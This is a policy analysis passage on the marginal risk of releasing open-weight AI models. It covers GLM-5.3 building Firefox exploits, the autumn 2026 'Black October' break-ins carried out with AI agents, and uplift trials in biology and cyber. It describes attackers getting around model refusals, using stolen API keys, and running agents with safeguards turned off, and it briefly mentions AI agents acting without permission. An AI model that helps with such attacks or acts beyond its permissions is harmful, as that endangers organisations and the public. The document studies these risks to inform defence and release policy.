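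GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attempt had a 48-hour limit, and the fastest took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 at providers' prices.

The six successes are not fully independent, because three of the versions were minor updates to the other three. For the most recent versions, the model also needed an unpublished flaw, and KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) says that it rediscovered this flaw by itself in every attempt. That supports Anand's doubts that whoever finds a flaw is the only one to find it, but it also means that several attacks depended on the same flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. They expect the change to make similar attacks considerably harder, but had not tested the new version.

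The $1,000 price also leaves out preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including early trials and work on the test environment. A criminal would have to do some of that work too, though only once, and could then sell the result to others. The researchers spent about the same amount on Google's Chrome and never compromised it. They don't treat this failure as good evidence that Chrome is safe, since a better prompt or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

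No provider, including Z.ai, refused or interrupted the work. The researchers had called it a security exercise but otherwise behaved as an attacker would. This complicates the case for withholding weights, because control over access protects people only if the company uses it. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 private, it could have monitored every customer, but it did not stop the researchers when they used its own service.

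The marginal risk shown by the experiment is wider access to an existing ability. Mythos Preview had already built exploits from Firefox patches, and Anthropic found that the models it sells to the public could also build some with their safeguards off. Measuring what GLM-5.3 added would require giving the same task to closed models with their usual safeguards on. Ament and colleagues make no claim about how open-weight models affect the overall balance between attack and defence.

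The researchers recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, shipping them sooner, and not publishing several at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Firefox and Chrome have both moved to weekly updates, which is fast for the industry but slow compared with a 12-hour attack. According to KIberblick, the researchers worry most about phones and home routers, whose updates often take weeks or months. Keeping fixes private also offers only limited protection, because models are getting better at reconstructing source code from a finished program, as Mythos Preview showed with Windows.

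### "Black October"

Security specialists called the run of incidents that became public during this experiment "Black October". *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) includes under that name flaws that researchers disclosed, break-ins by criminals, AI agents that acted without permission, and human error. The name is therefore a poor measure of how much harm attackers did with AI, and a worse one of how much they did with open weights.

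The most serious disclosure concerned PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. Researchers using AI found two flaws in it, together called php2shell, that were about a decade old. On 21 October European governments took some of their websites offline as a precaution, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had not yet seen anyone exploit the flaws. On 26 October CISA listed them as actively exploited and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to repair their systems.

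Researchers had used AI for defence in this case, and their disclosure started the race. Without it, the flaws would have stayed in place for criminals to find with the same tools. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI has made old flaws easier to find and exploit without speeding up the defence. He thinks the imbalance may be temporary, because AI could eventually install urgent patches automatically without disrupting websites.

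The best evidence of a wider rise in attacks is a Reuters survey of 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms. Most reported a sharp increase in breaches in October, and many put it between 30 and 100 per cent, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). The head of Sygnia, an Israeli firm, said it turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first half of the year. On the same day, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, reported that requests to investigate suspected breaches had tripled.

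The reported rise is probably real. The reports came from the United States, Israel, Europe and Japan, and a firm that turns away paying customers has little reason to invent demand. But these firms sell protection against hackers, and some compared October with the previous October while others compared it with the rest of 2026. Suspected breaches also rise when people are frightened, even if nobody has broken in. The rise came a month or two after GLM-5.3's release, but this is weak evidence that the model caused it. Closed models and the programs that turn models into agents were improving at the same time, and the supply of newly published flaws was growing.

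The security company CrowdStrike documented activity aimed at more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026). These are targets, which usually far outnumber successful break-ins.

### Which models the attackers used

Several of the best-documented attacks with AI did not depend on open weights. Smith (2025) reported in November that Anthropic had disrupted a large-scale attack run with Claude. The hacker in Addis Ababa used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own. Earlier in 2026, Russian-speaking criminals used Cursor, a commercial coding assistant, to help break into a Belgian chemical company and at least six other firms (Claims Journal, 2026). Whichever model Cursor was running for them, a company controlled their access to it and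 could have cut them off.

Palo Alto Networks documented the clearest case of an attacker using an open-weight model. The attacker sent orders over the messaging service Telegram to an agent running on DeepSeek, which looked for vulnerable targets, gathered attack tools and launched attacks on its own. The attacker had also set up models from four other Chinese families (Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax), but used Western products such as Claude Code only a little, partly to test connections. The case shows a preference for open-weight models, but it is weaker evidence of what they can do, because the attacker manually carried out the exploitation that had a confirmed effect.

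A larger campaign used both open and closed models. From 25 September, one hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and got into about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, puts the cost at about $5,000 in tokens from DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code, or roughly $50 for each company breached. The original Reuters report, carried by Claims Journal as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), describes the hacker as Chinese-speaking.

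The campaign shows that attackers use open-weight models, but it does not show that publishing the weights made the campaign possible. The hacker was buying tokens, so someone else was running the models. If DeepSeek itself sold the tokens for its model, keeping the weights private would have changed nothing unless the company had also watched for abuse. If another host sold them, it could offer the model only because the weights were public.

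The security company TrendAI investigated three other campaigns that autumn, apparently by different people, but could not tell which models the attackers had used, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). In one, 44 agents probed at least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan. In another, a person led the attack over 24 days and used a language model for planning and making tools. In the third, AI only helped an experienced operator write scripts.

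The first of those campaigns used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source program that can run on an open or a closed model, so its use doesn't show whether the attackers relied on open weights. Nobody has publicly tied a particular model to the Binance theft or to the attacks that followed the PHP disclosure either.

Attackers also steal access to models. In October, a hacker's agent spent 48 hours attacking the coding platform OpenCode, and the attackers ran up bills of up to $1,700 on their victims' accounts. Knutsson (2026), in *AI-powered cyberattacks fuel 'Black October' fears*, reports that a start-up founder was charged $449 by OpenAI and Anthropic after somebody stole his access keys. A stolen account also lets an attacker get past identity checks, at least until the owner notices the charges. One of TrendAI's three operators was looking for computers to run models on cheaply. So free weights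 have not removed the demand for closed models or computing power.

The documented cases probably understate the use of open-weight models. Investigators learn about a model on a private machine mainly when attackers leave a server exposed, as all three operators in the Japanese cases did. In June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's refusals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These discussions are evidence of interest in the model, but don't establish that anyone used it successfully.

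Many of these attacks needed no new exploits. The operators TrendAI described got in through default passwords and flaws that were already public. Knutsson reports that Microsoft described hackers who tried common passwords on many accounts and entered cloud systems in under three hours. TrendAI compared the work to looking for unlocked doors, except that attackers can now try thousands at once. An older DeepSeek model is good enough for that, so withholding GLM-5.3 would have done little to stop it.

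Joshua Saxe had expected something similar. His *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argued that no single task holds criminals back, and that the change would come from people supervising teams of agents through every stage of a break-in. He also expected criminals to run the models privately. The autumn's evidence supports that less well, since the hacker who breached 100 companies paid for tokens. If Saxe is right, familiar precautions should still work against much of the danger, and the experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) agree. But those precautions don't protect organizations that haven't taken them, and agents make it easy to search for such organizations.

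### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

Nathan Lambert argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He expected that a leak would have led to more incidents, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden change in the level of danger. He argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same capability threshold, and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. He said that those who warned about open weights had made a testable prediction that was about to fail.

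On 30 October, after the PHP disclosure and the Binance theft, Lambert reconsidered. He first collected what the other side had said in April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had warned that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos because attackers would have new flaws for essentially all software. Lambert thought Mowshowitz's prediction was more reasonable than the other two statements, which he considered exaggerated.

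He largely stood by his claim but said he was nervous about it and was no cyber expert. He partly retracted the word "fine", which he thought understated the burden on anyone who had not expected a turbulent period. He said industry would have to change how it works with software, at considerable expense. He still saw a large difference between technology companies working very hard to keep people safe and public infrastructure failing. He thought Epoch's Firefox result illustrated how many things have to go right for an attacker, who must also get victims to visit a malicious page. Getting them to visit is a modest obstacle, since criminals have been luring people to web pages for decades.

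Lambert also took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. The Reuters survey, published a month later, makes this harder to accept. A busy response firm is doing its job, but Sygnia also turned victims away.

His comparison has a more basic weakness. GLM-5.3 reached the public almost five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Glasswing's members spent those months finding and repairing flaws. The events of September are therefore weak evidence of what would have followed a leak in April, before those repairs. GLM-5.3 also completed far fewer V8 exploits than Mythos Preview had, though it made fewer attempts. A leak would, however, have given the model to every defender, not only Anthropic's partners. Defenders would still have had to write, ship and install each fix, while an attacker could have started at once.

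The warnings are no easier to judge. Wiblin did not say how much damage counts as a disaster, and Anthropic's "could" is compatible with almost any outcome. A $6 billion theft is a disaster for Binance, but as Lambert points out, hackers were robbing cryptocurrency exchanges long before they had language models. The period was also short, and CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous over the following 12 months (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). By the end of November, the worst predictions had not come true, but Lambert's early impression that little had changed had also turned out to be wrong.

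### What a delay is worth

How much the five months helped depends on how quickly defenders repaired things. Suppose they know of 100 flaws and fix a fifth of the remaining ones each month. After t months the number still open is

100 × 0.8ᵗ.

A two-week pause, like the one Z.ai took for security checks, leaves 89 flaws open, while a six-month pause leaves 26. At this rate, defenders need about three months to halve the number of open flaws, so a two-week pause achieves little, however carefully the developer uses it.

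The numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out a lot. It assumes that nobody finds new flaws, but models are finding thousands of them. It also assumes that every device eventually gets an update, but many routers and hospital machines never do. The table shows what happens if ten new flaws are added each month or, separately, if 15 of the original 100 are in devices that will never be updated.

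| Delay | Basic case | Ten new flaws a month | 15 flaws never fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 89 | 95 | 91 |
| 143 days, from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3 | 35 | 68 | 45 |
| Six months | 26 | 63 | 37 |
| One year | 7 | 53 | 21 |

If ten new flaws are found each month and defenders fix a fifth of the list, the list never falls below 50, because at that size they fix only as many flaws as are found. Waiting longer soon stops helping, and only faster repair can reduce that minimum. If defenders fixed two-fifths each month, the list would settle at 25. This is a reason to use a delay to speed up repairs as well as to find more flaws.

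Counting open flaws also overstates how much a delay helps any one organisation. In the basic case, each original flaw has a 26 per cent chance of still being open after six months. If a company's systems contain ten of these flaws and the chances are independent, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one is still open, which may be enough to let an attacker in. After a year, the chance is still about 51 per cent. The company does better if it first fixes the flaws reachable from the internet, but the formula doesn't account for this because it treats all flaws alike.

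Delaying the release of a model's weights doesn't hold back every attacker. Some would use a closed model through a stolen account, and others, like the hacker who breached 100 companies, can already do what they want with an older model. If half of attackers have one of these alternatives, the delay can protect people only from the other half.

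## How the cyber evidence compares with the biological evidence

Delaying a release helps less against a biological attack than against a cyberattack, because defenders can use the delay to patch software but have no equivalent fix for the human body. A biological attack could also kill far more people, yet there is much less evidence about how much AI models would help someone carry one out. A computer can test a model's hacking ability overnight, while the largest laboratory trial in biology took 153 people and eight weeks. Having less evidence about biological attacks does not mean the risk from them is lower.

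### The two arguments point by point

| Point | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Hospitals, power or payments fail for a long time, and some people die | A pandemic kills millions |
| Frequency | Attacks happen every day | Deliberate attacks are rare, and none has caused a pandemic |
| Between knowledge and harm | The attacker runs code and soon sees whether it worked | The attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill |
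| Repair afterwards | Often possible, though nobody can recall stolen data | Medicine helps the living, but the dead stay dead |
| Fixing the weakness first | Maintainers can patch a flaw once they know of it, though some devices never get the patch | Vaccines and other defences take years and don't cover every pathogen |
| When a wrong forecast shows | Usually within months | Possibly never |

The worst biological and cyber cases overlap more than the table shows. A poison such as ricin harms only the people it reaches, and a cyberattack on a hospital can kill. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), released with an American open-weight model in November, classes attacks on critical infrastructure that cause casualties as severe cyber outcomes. But no plausible cyberattack spreads from person to person, so the largest biological disasters are much larger than the largest cyber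 ones.

Cyber and biological misuse differ most in the step from knowledge to harm. A finished exploit is a file, so anyone who copies it has the weapon. An attacker can also try hundreds of times, as OpenAI assumed when it estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need. Someone following a laboratory procedure has to buy materials, and may wait days to find out that a step has failed and still not know why.

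That physical work gives defenders places to intervene that don't depend on the model. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. Reflection AI tested whether open-weight models could disguise ten sequences from such checks. Three other AI models graded the attempts, giving Kimi K3 an average of 46 per cent and Reflection's own model, Beam, 28 per cent. Nobody ordered any DNA, so the test didn't establish whether a real supplier would have been fooled, but the scores suggest that suppliers should test their checks against current models.

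Mistaken forecasts about cyber risk soon become apparent. Nathan Lambert, for example, reconsidered his view of GLM-5.3's release within a month. Years without a biological attack would be much weaker evidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence, from experience alone, that the yearly chance of a man-made pandemic is below 0.01 per cent, the world would have to go about 30,000 years without one.

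### Trials with people in biology

Models do very well on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. A METR staff member helped the research group Active Site test whether beginners could turn such answers into laboratory work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 beginners to use the best models of mid-2025 alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked by themselves on tasks that imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Nobody taught them the procedures or told them which materials to choose. The models' safety classifiers were off.

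Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). This null result is only weak evidence that AI does not help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

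Other measurements suggest that the models helped a little. The AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In that group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

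Both groups said that YouTube had helped them more than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations are better than text for teaching skills such as keeping cells free of contamination. But they warn against treating their result as a worst case. Models have improved since, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to build or get into.

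The gains are larger for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. It adds that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. If so, governments can learn little from trials with beginners about the people most likely to become dangerous.

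#### Plans for an attack

Researchers can avoid laboratory work by asking people to write a plan and having experts grade it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this kind at Amazon, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the subject. One group wrote plans with a model from the start, a second wrote them without it, and a third wrote them without it and then used it to revise them. This lets researchers measure the model's help with writing a plan separately from its help with improving one.

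Graders sometimes rated the instructions in the AI-assisted plans as highly as an expert's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. A model can evidently give expert-level instruction without making the whole plan more likely to work. Amazon develops models, so it has an interest in reassuring results, though it did report the improvement for radiological weapons.

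Reflection AI ran a smaller trial before releasing Beam. It asked twenty people with no scientific education to spend five hours each planning how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. An expert checked their plans against 14 indicators. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would be about 1.1.

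Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial can't establish that because nobody in it worked without a model. The many zeros are somewhat reassuring, but averages are a poor guide to a danger that needs only one capable person. With ten people in each group, nobody can tell whether the score of 56 was a fluke. Because Reflection left several key indicators out of the grading to keep the list from helping an attacker, a high score doesn't mean that the plan would have worked.

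#### Thresholds that developers treat as reached

Some developers act as though the danger already exists. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 and, in its September 2026 system card, Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern making known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that Claude Fable 5 had not reached CB-2, which concerns new weapons, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

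These judgements don't contradict the trial by Hong and colleagues, because they concern newer models and, for CB-2, more capable attackers. "Treating" a model as having a capability is also a precaution, which a company can take without showing that a beginner would succeed.

Claude Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards for both biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, Anthropic can adjust these safeguards after release.

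### A controlled trial of cyberattack

One large randomised trial, which the UK's AISI commissioned from RAND, has measured how much AI helps people attack computers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 participants tried three multi-stage attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. About half of the participants had access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

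The cyber result resembles the one in biology. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most differences between the groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with a technical background. It helped novices most with the first questions, perhaps because early success kept them going.

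These figures probably understate how much an open-weight model could help the same people. Half of those with AI had requests refused, and 40 per cent of that half had to ask at least three more times. An attacker using a model with its refusals removed would not lose that time.

Data from a hacking competition suggest that novices gain less than experts. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams using AI agents did much better than similar teams without them, while less skilled teams did worse. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used agents with 958 that did not. The teams were not randomly assigned, so those with agents may have differed in other ways. RAND's trial is better evidence about who gains, though the difference it found between novices and technical people is uncertain.

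#### How quickly the result aged

RAND published the trial, in which participants had eight hours and a chatbot, on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported giving the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a program hung.

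The trial measured how much a chatbot helps a person who does the hacking, but by the time it was published, models could do the hacking themselves. Opus 4.6 was released soon after the last participants finished. By June, someone running the open-weight GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated about equal to Opus 4.6, might have been able to repeat much of the result without any company monitoring them, although Sperisen and colleagues did not test that model.

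Sperisen and colleagues point out that nobody defended the systems in these challenges, and that tests of attack alone don't measure how AI helps defenders. So although the follow-up shows that novices gained a great deal of ability, it doesn't show how many more real organisations they could break into.

A biology trial could become outdated in the same way, though perhaps unevenly. An agent that designs DNA sequences does work that a beginner would do badly, but it can't do the physical laboratory work, at least until attackers can send that work to automated laboratories. The finding about computer-based tasks may therefore already understate what current models can do, while the laboratory result should stay accurate for longer.

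### Why cyber produces more evidence

The Beam report contains both kinds of test. Irregular supplied 50 capture-the-flag puzzles for the cyber test, and a program could grade them. The biology test required Reflection AI to recruit 20 people, commission a grading scheme and have an expert read every plan. The cyber test can be rerun on the next model without recruiting anyone.

A cyber test can mismeasure a model's ability even when it is scored automatically. Beam solved only nine of the 14 easy puzzles, while most other models solved nearly all of them, but it solved the second-highest number of hard ones. That pattern is odd for a model that is simply weak. Reflection AI notes that it had not adapted its agent software to security work, so Beam might do better with other software. Others can test that guess in days now that the weights are public.

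Repeating the same test on successive models also shows trends. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released over 18 months on the same two simulated networks. A laboratory study takes much longer. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), observers have to watch participants throughout, and ethical review, experiments and analysis can take weeks to months. A careful laboratory study of GLM-5.2 could easily have ended after GLM-5.3 came out.

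Cyber also has a public record of real attacks involving AI, which biology almost entirely lacks. But this record can miss important features of an attack. Anthropic scores the misuse it finds using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The spying campaign it stopped in November 2025 got the maximum score of 100, yet used only about as many techniques as a medium-risk attacker. The campaign was unusual because an AI agent coordinated the work, and the catalogue has no entry for that.

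#### The trap

Researchers have good reason to keep some biology tests private, because a list of the questions that separate a workable plan from a failure would help an attacker. But the secrecy often extends to the results. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complained that Google and Anthropic had both described safety tests in their reports without giving the results. Gupta and colleagues cite a review of developers' reports that found that none met a common standard for reporting chemical and biological tests.

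Some developers may have had little to publish. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a trial of how much its model helped people. Government reports are also more detailed on cyber than on biology. CAISI gave margins of error for GLM-5.2's cyber scores, but CAISI's test of the model's biology safeguards used private questions and did not grade answers for accuracy.

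A minister who reads these reports will see many precise cyber figures and few biological ones. Cyber risks may then dominate the debate because they are easy to measure and publish, even if biological risks are greater. The standard of marginal risk is sensible, but it can make this problem worse, because a danger that researchers can't measure or won't describe will tend to count as no added risk, however large it is.

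Secrecy can also make a danger seem greater than it is. If a company says its private tests were alarming, outsiders can't check whether the tests were good or whether raising the alarm served the company's interests. Publishing the scores without the questions partly addresses this problem. Reflection AI did this with SecureBio's test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, and Irregular's puzzles are also private.

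Cyber risk is easier to measure, but that explains at most part of why the debate shifted towards it. Biology dominated the debate in 2023, when almost nobody had measured either risk. Cyber overtook it after models began to build exploits and attackers began to use agents in real break-ins. The cyber risk itself seems to have grown, and the biological risk seems to have grown too, though nobody has measured well by how much.

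### Measurable harm or rare catastrophe

One response is to give more weight to the risk with the better evidence. Lambert comes close to this view when he writes in Interconnects that cyber risk is the more tangible of the two. A practical argument for it is that people can imagine almost any technology leading to catastrophe, so if an unmeasured chance were enough to stop a release, a developer could never answer the objection. Governments can also correct rules based on measurements when the measurements change.

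The opposing view is that society can learn from mistakes only if it can recover from them. Companies have recovered from thousands of break-ins and improved their defences afterwards, but a government that waits for comparable evidence about engineered pandemics may not get it until the first one happens. On this view, a rare, irreversible disaster can outweigh many repairable losses, and poor evidence is a reason for caution.

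Some invented numbers make the disagreement clearer. Suppose that one release adds 30 percentage points to the chance of a cyberattack that costs $2 billion. Its expected cost, meaning the loss multiplied by the added chance, is

0.30 × $2 billion = $0.6 billion.

Another release adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. Its expected cost is

0.0001 × $10 trillion = $1 billion.

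The biological risk is larger, even though the release would almost certainly not cause a pandemic. If the release adds only a tenth as much to the chance of a pandemic, or 0.001 percentage points, the expected cost falls to $0.1 billion and the cyber risk is six times the biological risk. The two risks are equal when the release adds 0.006 percentage points.

No existing test can distinguish 0.01 points from 0.001. The cyber estimate is also far from precise, but an ordinary error in it matters less. If the true figure is 20 or 40 points instead of 30, the expected cost is $0.4 billion or $0.8 billion, still between the biological estimates of $0.1 billion and $1 billion. The ranking therefore depends mostly on the unknown biological figure.

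That isn't a reason to set the unknown number to zero. Someone who thinks 0.01 and 0.001 equally likely should use their average, 0.0055 points, which gives an expected cost of $0.55 billion, almost the same as the cyber figure. The higher estimate accounts for nearly all of that average, so even someone who doubts it has to take it seriously unless they can show it is very improbable. But anyone could use the same arithmetic to produce a large expected cost by inventing a large enough disaster, so an estimate of this kind needs an argument for its probability as well as its cost.

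Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what the results of a future laboratory trial would imply for the world. They associated a fivefold uplift with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If the chance of a $10 trillion pandemic began at 0.01 per cent, doubling it would add 0.01 percentage points, as in the example. Hong and colleagues' range for the uplift from mid-2025 models stops at about 2.6, so those models probably fell well short of fivefold. The doubling is also only a forecast, and it covers models in general, so a single release would account for only part of it.

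Measuring harm in dollars also leaves out whether it can be reversed. Stolen money still exists, and most companies recover from an attack, while a pandemic's deaths are permanent. People who care most about irreversible loss will rank the biological release as worse at a lower probability than 0.006 points.

### What each kind of evidence shows about marginal risk

The ranking below puts the most direct evidence about marginal risk first. Benchmarks would place much higher in a ranking by precision.

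| Rank | Evidence | What it can show about marginal risk | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human uplift | How much more people achieve with the new model than with existing tools | Whether they would attack, and how defenders would respond |
| 2 | Malicious fine-tuning | How far an attacker could push the weights beyond existing models | Better training methods, and the person's own skill |
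| 3 | Incidents | Which harms have really followed from earlier models | Whether they would have happened without open weights |
| 4 | Benchmark score | Whether the model does a task better than models already available | How much the task matters in a real attack |
| 5 | Lag | How long closed models have had a similar ability | Whether another open-weight model already has it |

Human uplift is the strongest evidence only if the comparison group has the right tools. Hong and colleagues gave theirs the internet without AI, so they measured what models add in general. Reflection AI gave its comparison group Kimi K3, the kind of model people could already download. That comes much closer to measuring what a release would add, which is the question a developer has to answer, but the groups were too small to answer it. A larger trial with both comparison groups would show what the release adds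 and how much help people were already getting from existing models.

In cyber, tests of maliciously fine-tuned models may be the strongest evidence. When an agent can carry out most of an attack by itself, testing the agent comes close to testing what a novice could do with it. RAND's two studies show how misleading a trial with chatbots can be once agents are available. In biology, a person still has to do the laboratory work, so testing a maliciously fine-tuned model cannot replace a trial with people.

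Incidents would rank higher as evidence if investigators could usually identify the model and tell what the attacker would have done without it. That information was mostly missing for the autumn's break-ins. Incidents also come too late to affect the decision to release the model that made them possible, though they can inform the next release decision. If policymakers waited for incidents in biology, they would have no evidence until somebody had already attacked.

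Beam's results show why trials are better evidence than benchmarks, since a model can outscore experts on test questions and still fail to make beginners competent. On SecureBio's pathogen questions, all 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI tested scored above 31 per cent, its reference score for human experts. Beam scored highest, at 61 per cent, one point above Kimi K3. Yet in the trial with people, Beam's users scored lower than Kimi's, and nearly everyone in both groups scored zero.

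Lag behind the closed frontier comes last because it compares a release with closed models instead of with the open models attackers already have. If two developers publish equally capable models a week apart, their lags differ by only seven days, but the second release gives attackers almost nothing new. Lag still helps show how much time defenders have had, which affects how much damage a release can do.

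The weaker kinds of evidence still help testers decide when to gather the stronger kinds. If a model does worse than existing open-weight models on a wide range of tests, its release probably adds little danger, and a laboratory trial would be hard to justify. Testers first have to check that the low scores reflect the model's ability, since three settings in the control program once hid most of GLM-5.3's. If a model clearly does better than existing open-weight models, testers need to use hostile training and, in biology, a trial with people before anyone can say how much danger its release would add.
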